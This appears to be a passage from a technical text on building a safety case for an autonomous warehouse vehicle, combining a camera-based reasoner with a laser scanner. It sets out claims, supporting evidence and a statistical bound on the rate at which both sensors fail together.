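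Suppose the main claim is that the vehicle fails to stop in at most one in 1,000 encounters with a person in its path. This claim cannot be supported with the camera alone, because the vehicle in the earlier example failed to stop in 7 out of 100 such encounters.

The engineers therefore add a laser scanner that applies the brakes for anything taller than 30 centimetres, whatever the reasoner concludes. The vehicle now fails to stop only if the camera and the scanner both fail, or if the control software or the brakes do. The safety case needs evidence for each part:

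| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If the perceived facts about a person on the path are true, StopFor follows | proof from the axioms, with a derivation that a small program can check |
| The axioms suit this warehouse | review by people who work there, and records of incidents |
| The control software brakes for every StopFor fact, for every scanner alarm and whenever the perceived facts contradict one another | model checking and tests of the program |
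| The camera and the scanner rarely fail on the same person | joint test with people on the path |
| The brakes work | hardware failure rates and maintenance |

The test has to cover both sensors at once because their errors may coincide. Suppose the engineers stage 10,000 separate encounters that represent normal operation, and both sensors fail in two of them. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of joint failure is at most 6.3 in 10,000. If the brakes fail in at most one encounter in 10,000 and the other claims hold without exception, the sum bound gives 7.3 in 10,000, which meets the target.

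The test measures how often the sensors fail to report a person correctly. The proof connects that result to the vehicle's behaviour by guaranteeing that a correct report leads to a command to stop. The engineers therefore do not have to test the reasoner on every combination of objects that the camera might report.

The safety case also has to state which changes invalidate each piece of evidence. The engineers have to repeat the proofs after adding an axiom, and the joint test when the warehouse issues grey winter jackets.
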